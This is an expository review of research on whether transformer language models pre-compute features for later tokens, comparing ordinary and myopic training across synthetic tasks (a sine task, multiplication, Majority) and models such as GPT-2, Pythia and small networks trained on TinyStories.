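The triangle sorts the gradient by pairs of positions, which suits a question about total loss. To explain why a particular feature exists, one has to sort it with respect to the hidden state in which the feature appears. Rofin and colleagues do this with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value untouched in the forward pass and treats it as a constant during backpropagation. Let $\ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$ be the loss at position $j$ with a stop-gradient on the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $k$. Its value equals $\ell_j$, but its gradient lacks every contribution that would have passed through that hidden state. The difference $\nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$ is therefore exactly the part that does pass through it, and three components follow:

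$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\,\mathrm{sg}}, \\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}} \right), \\
\text{shared} &= \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the three cancels the stop-gradient terms and leaves the whole gradient. Only positions after $i$ contribute to the second line, because earlier losses don't depend on the hidden state at $i$.

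For the hidden state at "keys", the direct component comes from predicting "to". The pre-cached component comes from later predictions that use the column at "keys", such as the prediction of "are". The shared component is everything else, including the signal from all the other columns, which use the same weights. This component doesn't pass through the hidden state at "keys", but it still alters that state by changing the weights.

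Whether a gradient counts as direct or pre-cached depends on the feature. For example, some gradient flows from the loss at "cabinet" through the hidden state at "cabinet", then through attention into the computation at "keys". This gradient is pre-cached for a feature in the hidden state at "keys", but direct for a feature in the hidden state at "cabinet", because it comes from that column's own prediction. Wu and colleagues' triangle always places it above the diagonal, so adding up the direct components of many features would not reproduce the diagonal.

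### Why circuit sharing survives myopic training

Myopic training removes the terms above the diagonal, but circuit sharing continues because all the diagonal terms update the same weights. If a feature helps predict the next token at position 20, the diagonal term for that position can also make the feature appear at position 5, where it has no immediate use. A column at position 12 can then read the feature and benefit from it. This benefit doesn't show up in the gap because it involves no future gradient.

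A test whose only categories are pre-caching and breadcrumbs will classify this case as breadcrumbs, even though it doesn't meet the strict definition, because the feature didn't help the prediction at position 5. Rofin and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues did not analyse circuit sharing. A small myopia gap is therefore evidence that the network can predict nearly as well when trained without the future gradient, but it is weaker evidence that each column computes only what is useful for its own prediction.

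To separate the two, Rofin and colleagues also cut the sharing. In what they call untied training, the network uses one set of weights up to a chosen position and a second set after it. The second set can still read the keys and values that the first produced. Combining the two interventions gives four kinds of training, which differ in how a feature that is useful only after the boundary can arise before it:

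| | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Pre-caching and circuit sharing | Circuit sharing only |
| Separate weights before and after | Pre-caching only | Neither |

This was tested on small tasks in which the first ten tokens are random and the answer comes afterwards. In one task, which depends on the most frequent token so far, myopic networks with shared weights still succeeded. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token doesn't help predict the next one. Probes there recovered it least accurately from myopic networks without shared weights, and did better when the networks either shared weights or were trained non-myopically.

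Unlike pre-caching, circuit sharing can only carry a feature from positions where it helps predict the next token to positions where it doesn't. If a feature doesn't help with the immediate prediction at any position, no diagonal term will train it, so there is nothing to share. Many multi-step computations depend on such features. For example, a network may need to mark, in one layer, each token that follows the letter A so that a later layer in another column can collect the marked tokens. If the mark alone doesn't improve the next-token prediction wherever it is made, only the future gradient can train it. Rofin and colleagues conclude that pre-caching increases the range of algorithms a transformer can learn, while circuit sharing spreads what it has learned across positions.

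In an ordinary network, a feature may receive all three gradient components, and any one of them might have been enough to produce it. Removing the future gradient therefore shows only the part of its contribution that the other two cannot replace, which may be much less than the whole. Rofin and colleagues also developed a way to measure how much each component contributes during ordinary training.

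### What good prediction requires

The decompositions divide up the training signal, but they don't measure how much a model could gain from information that isn't needed to predict the next token. Other researchers start from the text and ask what an ideal predictor would have to track. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) answer this using computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of optimal prediction.

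They assume that a hidden Markov model generates the text. This is a machine with a few internal states that emits a token each time it moves from one state to the next. One of their examples produces 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer sees the tokens but not the state, and so can have only a probability for each state. That list of probabilities, $\eta$, is the belief state. When token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule updates it:

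$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the entries of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ are the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving between each pair of states, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is and sees 0 followed by 1. The machine must be about to emit the random bit, because only one history fits. If the observer sees 1 followed by 0 instead, the machine is equally likely to be about to emit the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a perfect predictor of that one token could treat them as the same. If that token is 0, however, the following token is certainly 0 after 0, 1, 0 and certainly 1 after 1, 0, 0, and a predictor that had discarded the difference between the two cases would have to guess.

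Shai and colleagues generalise from this. Two pasts with the same next-token probabilities may still differ in what they imply further on, and any such difference may eventually affect a next-token prediction. To keep the loss low along a whole sequence, a predictor has to retain every distinction between pasts that lead to different futures. Teoh and colleagues give the formal version, in which a summary $b_t$ of the first $t$ tokens is a belief state if

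$$P(X_{t+1}, \dots, X_T \mid b_t) = P(X_{t+1}, \dots, X_T \mid X_1, \dots, X_t).$$

A belief state can be much smaller than the past it summarises. A commenter on the first online version of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail needs only those two counts to predict later tosses, because the order of the earlier tosses doesn't matter.

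### Storing or rereading

For a recurrent network, the argument is nearly a proof. The network keeps information about the past only in its current state, so it can't recover anything that state lacks. Shai and colleagues cite an older theorem to this effect, but add that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". A transformer can look up earlier tokens again, so in the example above, the column at the third token could compute the position in the cycle from the first two. The stored columns together always contain a belief state, because the whole past is trivially a sufficient summary of itself. The open question is whether a single column has to contain one.

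The number of layers limits how much a column can recompute from raw tokens. The belief after a hundred tokens depends on the initial belief and the product of a hundred matrices. A column with 12 layers cannot multiply them one after another at one multiplication per layer, but it could in principle read partial products from earlier columns. If each column first combines two neighbouring matrices, then two such pairs, and so on, seven rounds cover a hundred tokens. The later column then depends on work that earlier columns did in advance. However, each earlier column also needs those partial products to compute its own belief, so its own next-token loss might have been enough to train them.

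*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information between positions to construct the belief state, so part of the computation happens when a position reads from earlier ones. It also describes Shai and colleagues as having shown that transformers which minimise next-token loss must represent the distribution over the entire future. Shai and colleagues are more cautious. They offer this as a hypothesis, with the information spread across the layers of each column, and say that their results support it.

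The most relevant of those results comes from a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this process and used linear regression to map its hidden states to the true beliefs. The distances between the mapped points matched the distances between the true beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). Fitting the regression to the beliefs somewhat favours the first comparison, but a network that tracked only the next token would not have distinguished belief states with the same next-token probabilities. The match appeared only when they joined the hidden states of all the layers. The last layer had lost much of the information, understandably, since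 only the next-token prediction remains to be made there.

The network therefore kept more in each column than the next token required, at least for a process with a handful of states and two tokens. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the same process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so this form was not strictly necessary. They also note that in natural language the space of beliefs would have more dimensions than a hidden state, so a network could at best store a compressed version.

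None of this shows which gradient trained the model to represent the beliefs. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, the position in the cycle determines the next token at two of the three points, but doesn't help predict it just before the random bit. The immediate losses at the first two points could train the weights to track the cycle, and because the weights are shared, the model would then track it everywhere. A myopic transformer might therefore represent all the belief states of that process through circuit sharing alone.

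Large language models also form belief states for processes they encounter only in the prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can read these beliefs from the hidden states and that altering them changes the next-token prediction. Because that prediction is a linear function of the belief, the part of the belief that affects the next-token prediction could account for the whole effect. The researchers therefore altered the belief without changing the next-token prediction, and could still read the altered information in other layers. Whether this information influences predictions at later positions "remains unresolved". Even where a column has been shown to store more than its own prediction requires, later columns may be using information from the prompt instead.

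## Synthetic tasks trained with and without the future gradient

In ordinary text, almost any feature that helps later could also help a little with the next token, so its origin is hard to establish. To remove this ambiguity, Wu and colleagues designed an artificial task in which a certain calculation never helps the next-token prediction of the column best placed to do it. They trained the same kind of network on this task with and without the future gradient.

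### The sine task

At each position $n$ the network receives two numbers. One, $x_n$, is random and comes from a standard normal distribution. The other, $z_n$, is a switch that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n .$$

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers $x$ when it is on. In the general definition, the sum has $a$ terms and the multiplier inside the sine is $b$, but Wu and colleagues always set both to 10. Each sequence has 64 positions.

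The sine of the current number, $\sin(10x_n)$, never appears in $y_n$, whether the switch is on or off. It can only help the next ten columns, and only those whose switch is on. This is true at every position, so a column's own loss never trains the feature, and circuit sharing can't explain it either.

The network is a small GPT-2 with two layers, two attention heads per layer and 128 numbers in each hidden state, adapted to take in and produce real numbers. Wu and colleagues describe two ways in which it could use its layers:

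| | Pre-caching algorithm | Brute-force algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Compute $\sin(10x_n)$ | Compute nothing |
| Layer 2, attention | Read the ten previous sines | Read the ten previous numbers |
| Layer 2, feedforward | Output their sum or $x_n$ | Take ten sines, then output their sum or $x_n$ |

Pre-caching takes much less computation because attention adds up the values it reads, so the second layer can sum ten stored sines in one step. The brute-force algorithm can't add up the raw numbers first, since the sine of a sum is not the sum of the sines, so it has to keep the ten numbers separate and compute ten sines in a single feedforward layer. Even one sine is fairly hard to compute, because $\sin(10x)$ goes through about three full waves as $x$ moves from −1 to 1. The brute-force algorithm also computes the same sine up to ten times, once for each column that uses it.

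For each of four values of $p$, Wu and colleagues trained one network ordinarily and one myopically, on 30 million sequences each. They used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The sum is the target at only a share $p$ of the positions, so they divided the loss by $p$ to make the results comparable. They give 1.26 as the score of a model that always outputs zero. For $p$ below 1, this is strictly the score of a model that copies $x_n$ correctly when the switch is off and outputs zero when it is on.

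The last column below is $(1-p)^{10}$, the probability that none of the next ten switches is on and the stored sine therefore goes unused.

| $p$ | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Chance that a sine goes unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0% |

The ordinary networks solved the task almost perfectly, while the myopic ones did little better than answering zero. Most surprisingly, the ordinary network learned to compute the sine even at $p = 0.01$, where about nine times out of ten ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$) no later column uses it. Before the division by $p$, the difference between the two networks here is only about 0.01 per position, so a small average benefit was enough to train the feature.

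At $p = 1$ the myopic network did no better than always answering zero, while at the other settings it did somewhat better. This may be because the other settings sometimes require a column to output $x_n$, so training encourages it to keep the number in its hidden state. Later columns can then read the number and roughly estimate the sum. At $p = 1$ the switch is always on, so no column needs its own $x_n$ and training no longer encourages even this breadcrumb.

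The task also shows that pre-caching need not make the current prediction much worse. The local myopia bonus, which is how much the current predictions would improve if each column stopped preparing for later tokens, can't be larger than the remaining loss. At $p = 0.3$ that loss is 0.0030 on the table's scale, whereas the measured gap between the two kinds of training is about 1.03. A column that only has to copy a number or add up stored sines has plenty of capacity left to compute one more sine.

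### Finding the sines with a probe

The low loss shows that the ordinary network computes the sines somewhere. To find out where, Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes to its hidden states on 50,000 sequences, with a separate probe for the sine of each recent number. Before the first layer, the hidden state correlated only with $x_n$. After the first layer, it also correlated with $\sin(10x_n)$, but not with the sine of any earlier number. After the second, it correlated with the sines of the current number and all ten before it. This order matches the pre-caching algorithm, whereas the brute-force algorithm does not need $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer.

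A probe can mislead if it does the calculation itself, but a linear probe can't take a sine. It can only fit a straight line to $x_n$, and the best straight line through so fast a wave is practically flat. For a standard normal $x$, the correlation is

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(x, \sin(10x)\big) = \frac{10\,e^{-50}}{\sqrt{(1-e^{-200})/2}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}.$$

The other inputs don't help, since they are independent of $x_n$. In principle, a probe could still reconstruct the sine wave from other nonlinear functions of $x_n$ that the first layer happened to compute. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how each number in the hidden state correlated with the sines. After the second layer, the ten previous sines all had the same pattern of correlations across these numbers, as expected if the network stores only their sum, along a single direction. The sine of the current number lay along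 a different direction, apparently left over from the first layer.

The same measurements suggested that the myopic network used a crude version of the brute-force algorithm. Wu and colleagues conclude that a transformer cannot do well on this task without pre-caching, but the experiment supports this only for the architecture they used. A network with more layers, or much wider ones, might compute all ten sines in the column that needs them, which would shrink the gap.

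### Multiplication

Multiplication is a less contrived task that also involves many intermediate results. Wu and colleagues trained the 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote all numbers with the last digit first and padded them with zeros to a fixed length. With four places for each factor, 73 becomes "3 7 0 0", and the answer to 73 × 45, which is 3285, becomes "5 8 2 3 0 0 0 0". They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, and used 1,024 test problems for each combination of lengths.

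When either number had at most three digits, both kinds of network were right at least 99% of the time. When both had seven or eight, neither got anywhere. The differences lie in between:

| Digits in first number | Digits in second number | Ordinary (% correct) | Myopic (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 98 | 45 |
| 4 | 7 | 100 | 34 |
| 7 | 4 | 96 | 60 |
| 4 | 8 | 99 | 26 |
| 8 | 4 | 51 | 41 |

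Much of the computation for multiplication evidently doesn't depend on the future gradient, since the myopic network still had considerable success without it. At each column of the answer, the network can attend directly to all the digits of both numbers and has 12 layers to combine them. It can also attend to the earlier columns of the answer, where the local losses have trained it to work on neighbouring digits.

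The ordinary network did much better when a four-digit number came before an eight-digit one than when the order was reversed, while the myopic network did worse. Wu and colleagues don't comment on this, but pre-caching could explain it. If the ordinary network multiplies the first number by each digit of the second as it reads that digit, then a short first number makes each step easier and a long second number provides more columns to work in. Myopic training doesn't reward starting before the answer begins. This is only a guess, since they did not probe these networks for partial products.

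### Work on filler tokens

A test with extra zeros gives more direct evidence of where the ordinary network does its computation. Wu and colleagues took the idea from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), which studied hidden computation on filler tokens, tokens that carry no information of their own. Wu and colleagues limited both numbers to five digits and trained new networks on two versions of the task, one in which each number took up exactly five positions and another in which it took up ten, so the last five were always zeros.

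A column in this part of the input needs almost no computation to predict the next token, because that token is always a zero or a fixed symbol, and position alone determines which. If the column does useful arithmetic anyway, its own loss can't be the reason. The zeros after the second number are especially convenient for this arithmetic, because the network has read both numbers by then and the answer has not yet started.

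The ordinary network did better with the extra zeros, reaching at least 99% accuracy for every combination of lengths. The myopic network did much worse with them. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 43% on two four-digit numbers and from 39% to 5% on two five-digit numbers.

The ordinary network's improvement is better evidence of pre-caching than the myopic network's decline. If the myopic network had just left the extra columns idle, its accuracy should have stayed about the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that it fell because the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits, which has nothing to do with pre-caching. The ordinary network received the same longer input and still improved. The added zeros contain no information about the numbers, so the improvement probably came from the extra computation. Circuit sharing could in principle also put some arithmetic into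 these columns, since the weights that compute the answer run there too. But the myopic network shares its weights in the same way and gained nothing from the zeros.

However, keeping the future gradient does not guarantee that a network will learn to prepare. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares standard fine-tuning with implicit chain of thought for teaching a transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. Implicit chain of thought starts with the intermediate steps in the training text and gradually removes them, so the network has to do them internally. According to the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, standard fine-tuning reached less than 1% accuracy and implicit chain of thought reached 100%. The researchers could decode running sums from the hidden states of the model trained with implicit chain of thought, but not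 from those of the model trained with standard fine-tuning.

Standard fine-tuning leaves the future gradient intact, so the failed network had a training signal for preparing the sums but did not learn to do so. When the steps were written out, each intermediate result was the next token to predict, so a column's own loss could help train the calculation. Wu and colleagues' ordinary network did learn products of this size without such help. The reversed digits and the large share of small numbers in its training data, both of which improved performance, may account for the difference. A network may therefore fail to prepare under ordinary training because it has no learnable path to the calculation, even though preparing would reduce its loss.

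### Majority and Conditioned Majority

Rofin and colleagues separated pre-caching from circuit sharing by experiment, which neither the sine task nor multiplication does. They used two small tasks with only three different tokens. In both, ten random tokens are followed by ten answer tokens. In Majority, every answer token is the most frequent token in the random part. In Conditioned Majority, it is the token that most often comes directly after an A in the random part. If several tokens tie, each answer token is a random choice among them.

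Suppose the random part is A B C C A B C A C C. C is the most frequent token, so the answer in Majority is C. In Conditioned Majority the answer is B, because B follows A twice and C follows A once.

Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with and without the future gradient, using either the same weights at every position or a separate set for the first ten positions. They ran each combination with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the first answer token, because a network can get every later answer token right by repeating the token it has just read.

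| Task | Ordinary, shared weights | Ordinary, separate weights | Myopic, shared weights | Myopic, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 ± 5 |
| Conditioned Majority | 99 ± 2 | 100 | 76 ± 1 | 76 ± 9 |

The Majority task needs no preparation by earlier columns, which only have to pass on the tokens they receive as input. The column that predicts the first answer token can attend equally to all the columns so far, and the sum of what it reads shows which token is most common. Some earlier columns still contained the most frequent token so far. Rofin and colleagues analyzed the training signal and attributed this mainly to circuit sharing. From the tenth token on, the feature starts to help with the immediate prediction, and their analysis gives a different result.

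Conditioned Majority is harder because the answering column must count only the tokens that came after an A. In the first layer, the key at the B in "A B" contains only that token and its position, so it looks the same as the key of a B that came after a C, apart from the position. Two attention layers can solve the problem together:

1. In the first layer, each column reads the token just before its own. The column at B can then mark its hidden state with "the previous token was A".
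2. In the second layer, the answering column looks for this mark. It reads the tokens of all the marked columns, and their sum shows which one is most common.

This is similar to an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In both, the first layer must add information about the preceding token to each column so that the second layer can find the right columns.

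Myopic training prevents the network from learning the first step of the circuit. The token after B is random, so the mark doesn't help the prediction at B. Only the loss at the answer could train the network to make the mark, and the gradient from that loss no longer reaches the computation at B. Without useful marks, the second layer can't learn to detect them either. Sharing the weights doesn't help, because the mark would first have to improve the immediate prediction at some other position. When Rofin and colleagues restored the future gradient, the networks reached 99% or more, even with separate weights.

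The myopic networks' 76% accuracy is less impressive than it may seem. A network could reach 100% only if the scoring accepted any of the tied tokens, and ties are common with three tokens and so few As. By a rough calculation, even a random guess would be right almost half the time. A network can do better without the circuit by guessing the most frequent token overall, which is also more likely to have followed an A often.

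Probes for the mark did worst on the myopic networks with separate weights. They did better on the myopic networks with shared weights, so sharing did carry some information about the previous token into the random part, but not enough to raise the accuracy. The ordinary networks with shared weights may not have learned the intended circuit either. The training signal for the mark came clearly from later losses in the ordinary networks with separate weights, but showed no clear pattern in those with shared weights. Rofin and colleagues think the networks with shared weights probably found a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut. This would also explain why they did slightly worse than the networks with separate weights.

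### From artificial tasks to text

These experiments show that gradient descent can teach a transformer to pre-cache, and that on some tasks a network of a given size fails without it. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in natural text, because each task includes columns that need almost no computation for their own predictions. A column in the sine task may only have to copy a number. Other columns predict either a padding zero, which is certain, or a random token, which no amount of computation can predict. Most next tokens in text are somewhere between these extremes, and better use of the column's capacity would usually improve the prediction a little. In text, preparing for later tokens may therefore worsen the prediction of the next one, which it did not do in these tasks.

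The tasks also rule out most breadcrumbs by design. The mark in Conditioned Majority is useless to its own column only because the tokens are random. In English, the previous token helps a lot in predicting the next one. For example, the word after "York" is much easier to predict if "New" came before "York", so a column's own loss would train it to read the preceding token. Later columns could then use this information to find earlier passages, and the network might learn an induction head without any future gradient.

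Even the result at $p = 0.01$, where the network learned to prepare for a rare event, doesn't carry over directly. The event was rare in each sequence, but 30 million sequences of 64 positions still require the sum about 19 million times, and each time gives the network a chance to learn the same function. The features that might be useful later in a text are far more varied, and the network would have far fewer chances to learn many of them.

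## Language models trained without the future gradient

An experiment on ordinary text can measure how much worse a language model becomes when myopic training prevents later losses from training its earlier columns, though it can't look for one telltale feature as the sine task did. Wu and colleagues measured this for GPT-2 and eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, while Rofin and colleagues used much smaller networks trained on children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss by 0.12 in GPT-2 and by 0.76 in the networks trained on stories. These increases differ so much that the details of the two experiments matter.

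### Giving each column a substitute past

Cutting the future gradient takes some care because every hidden state has two uses. The column at "keys" must still receive gradient from its own loss, including the part that runs through its attention to itself, but none from the loss at "cabinet". Standard attention computes one key and one value per column and gives them to every reader, so it can't treat the two uses differently. Wu and colleagues therefore built what they call myopic attention. A column uses its own key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ as usual, but reads substitutes $\tilde{k}_j$ and $\tilde{v}_j$ for every earlier column:

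$$\mathrm{head}_i = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_i}\, v_i + \sum_{j<i} e^{q_i \cdot \tilde{k}_j}\, \tilde{v}_j}{e^{q_i \cdot k_i} + \sum_{j<i} e^{q_i \cdot \tilde{k}_j}} .$$

(The formula leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.) Computing this one column at a time would be slow. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all columns, and $\mathrm{diag}$ sets everything off the diagonal of a matrix to zero, the whole sequence takes two steps:

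$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Q\tilde{K}^\top + \mathrm{diag}\big(Q(K-\tilde{K})^\top\big)\right), \qquad \mathrm{head} = A\tilde{V} + \mathrm{diag}(A)\,(V - \tilde{V}).$$

In both expressions, the first term treats every column as past, and the diagonal term corrects the one entry in each row where a column attends to itself. The usual mask still hides the columns to the right.

By changing the substitutes, Wu and colleagues obtained three different networks from the same mechanism:

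| Network | Substitute keys and values | What its loss helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | The network's own key and value matrices, applied to detached copies of its past hidden states | The myopia gap |
| Frozen past | Those of a finished ordinary network | The local myopia bonus |
| No context | Zeros | The benefit of context |

A detached copy has a stop-gradient, which changes how the myopic network learns but not the predictions it makes with a given set of weights.

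The frozen-past network is different even after training, because a second network must run alongside it to supply the past. In the no-context network, the earlier columns have keys of zero, so their attention scores are zero. Because $e^0 = 1$, these columns still take up some of the attention weight, but they contribute nothing. The network can use only the current token and its position, and Wu and colleagues call it a transformer bigram.

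### What GPT-2 loses

Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch on text from MS MARCO, a dataset built around web search questions. They cut each of 4.6 million sequences to 64 tokens and went through them once, for a total of about 294 million tokens and 9,000 training steps. The last column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigned to the correct token.

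| Network | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Frozen past | 3.26 | 3.8% |
| No context | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The estimated myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12. Context lowers the loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05, so the future gradient accounts for about 6% of that benefit. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

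However, the 6% depends on a very weak baseline. The no-context network has no access to the previous words, and much of the 2.05 probably comes just from having that access. A fairer comparison would add a network whose columns can access earlier tokens but can't use anything earlier columns computed from them. Its loss would presumably lie between 5.33 and 3.28, and only the gap between its loss and 3.28 would measure how much the earlier columns' computation reduces the loss. The 0.12 would be a larger share of that gap, perhaps a much larger one. Wu and colleagues did not train such a network. Their result shows that GPT-2 can predict nearly as well without the future gradient, but not that 94% of the useful information in its earlier columns consists of breadcrumbs.

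The frozen-past network provides an estimate of how much preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary network's next-token loss. Its columns read the same past as the ordinary network's, but no later columns read from them, so training can optimize them entirely for the next token. This lowers the loss by only 0.02. If preparation raises the ordinary network's next-token loss by roughly that much, its total benefit to later predictions is about 0.14, seven times as large. This calculation is loose because a network's local bonus isn't exactly the term in the gap that measures this increase, but it suggests that preparation in GPT-2 does little harm to next-token prediction.

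Wu and colleagues count the small bonus as further support for breadcrumbs, because the ordinary network gives up hardly any accuracy on the current token to improve its predictions of later ones. This argument is weaker than the one from the gap, since a network can prepare for later tokens with almost no loss of present accuracy, as it did in the sine task. The gap is therefore the more relevant number. A gap of 0.12 means that the myopic network gives the correct token about 11% less probability on average, and whether that counts as small is partly a matter of judgement.

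The estimate of 0.02 is also uncertain. It could be too low for two reasons. A single training run may not find the best possible replacement for the present columns. Also, as Wu and colleagues describe the mechanism, the new network reuses the frozen network's keys and values, so it can't learn its own way of extracting information from the past. The difference could also be partly chance, because Wu and colleagues report one loss per network, with no spread across random seeds.

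They suggest that a program could switch to the frozen-past network where the next token matters more than later ones, such as near the end of a text. However, a gain of 0.02 would hardly justify running two networks. They also suggest that myopic networks might be easier to interpret, since everything a column computes would be for its own prediction. But circuit sharing continues under myopic training, which weakens this second suggestion.

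### The gap by position

Because a single average doesn't show how the gap changes along the sequence, Wu and colleagues measured the loss of both GPT-2 networks at each position, using a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books. They moved the 64-token window along the sample so that the same word could appear early in one window and late in another, which reduces noise. The networks had trained on web text, so their losses were higher on this sample, at 4.67 for the ordinary network and 4.77 for the myopic one, but the gap of 0.10 was nearly the same as before.

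The myopic network predicted better than the ordinary one at the start of the window, but quickly fell behind as the preceding context grew longer. Pre-caching in the ordinary network would produce this pattern. Its first columns use some of their computation to prepare for later tokens but have almost no earlier work to draw on, while its later columns benefit from the preparation before them. The pattern is harder to explain if myopic training simply makes a network worse at everything, for example by making training less stable, because the myopic network should then have done worse at the start too.

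It also means that the gap depends on the length of the window. Even if the gap stopped growing after 64 tokens, a longer window would contain a smaller share of the early positions where the myopic network does better, so the average gap would rise. Each column would also have more later positions to prepare for, an average of about 512 in a window of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 can process, compared with 31.5 in a window of 64. Some kinds of preparation can't help within 64 tokens, such as working out early in a document what its later sections will need. The gap is therefore probably larger than the measured 0.12 when people use GPT-2 normally, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

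### Larger models

GPT-2 might show a small gap because it is too small to do much pre-caching. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran ordinary and myopic training on Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. Each run used the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile. From the 70-million-weight model upwards, the gap in loss between the two kinds of training increased with model size, and the gap in scores on language benchmarks followed a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes "non-negligible" in larger models such as Pythia 2.8B.

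These runs are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 experiment because they didn't start from random weights. Ten million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch, so Wu and colleagues started every run from the published model, which had already had ordinary training on about 300 billion tokens. The additional training used 640 million tokens, about 0.2% as many.

Both runs for a given size therefore began with identical weights. Because cutting the gradient doesn't alter the predictions, they also began with identical losses, and the gap was exactly zero. What Wu and colleagues measured is how far the two runs had moved apart by the end. This could differ from the true myopia gap in either direction:

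- **Too small.** The published models may already pre-cache. Myopic training no longer rewards the features involved, but it doesn't specifically remove them either. If a feature takes up capacity that the current prediction doesn't need, it can survive, and the supposedly myopic model continues to benefit from it.
- **Too large.** A model that relies on pre-cached features has to reorganise itself when training starts to overwrite them. After such a short run it may have lost the old features without having found the best myopic replacement.

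Either error could vary with model size, so part of the trend may come from the procedure. For example, a large model might have more unused capacity in which old features survive, or more pre-cached features to lose.

The training settings also varied with model size. Each step used 512 sequences for models of up to 160 million weights, but only 64 for the 2.8-billion-weight model. The largest model therefore took about 156,000 steps and the smallest about 20,000. The learning rate was also five times lower for the largest model. The ordinary and myopic versions of each model used the same settings, so the settings can't produce a gap between them on their own, but they could affect how quickly the two versions diverge.

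Still, the direction of the trend is plausible, because a larger model has more capacity to spare for preparation and can learn more of the rare calculations for which preparation helps. The trend is moderate evidence that 0.12 would be too low for larger models, but not a sound basis for extrapolation. The largest Pythia model in the experiment has 2.8 billion weights, and the Llama model that Ma and Rui probed has 25 times as many.

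Wu and colleagues also used checkpoints from Pythia-410M's original training to split the gradient into the myopic part, which adjusts each column for its own prediction, and the future part. The myopic part was consistently larger. They take this to mean that the immediate prediction dominates training.

However, the relative size of the two parts is a poor measure of pre-caching. When the total loss is at its minimum, the whole gradient is zero, so the two parts must cancel, as in the earlier toy example. They are then equally large however much the network pre-caches. Early in training, the myopic part could be larger just because simple next-token statistics are the easiest thing to learn. A small future part that always points in the same direction can also build up a feature over many thousands of steps, while a larger myopic part that fluctuates from batch to batch may change little.

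### A larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues obtained a very different result with TinyStories, a dataset of short stories that GPT-4 wrote in language a small child could understand. Even a tiny model can learn to continue such stories. The researchers trained four-layer networks on random 64-token excerpts, using ten random seeds for each kind of training. The ordinary networks reached a loss of 2.53 ± 0.10 and the myopic ones 3.29 ± 0.02.

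This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in GPT-2. On average, the ordinary networks gave the correct token about 2.1 times as much probability. Rofin and colleagues did not train a no-context network, so we can't calculate the gap as a share of the benefit of context. If such a network had a loss of 5.33, as one did on web text, the share would be 27%. But the stories use a much simpler vocabulary, so the no-context loss is probably lower and the share higher.

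Rofin and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is necessary for generating coherent text but not for simple syntax, which probes could decode about equally well from both kinds of network. The losses don't fully support the claim about coherence. The myopic networks' higher loss shows that they predict worse, but Rofin and colleagues did not compare the coherence of stories from the two kinds of network.

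The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | GPT-2 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Web text | Children's stories |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Training steps | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences processed | 4.6 million | About 1 million |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

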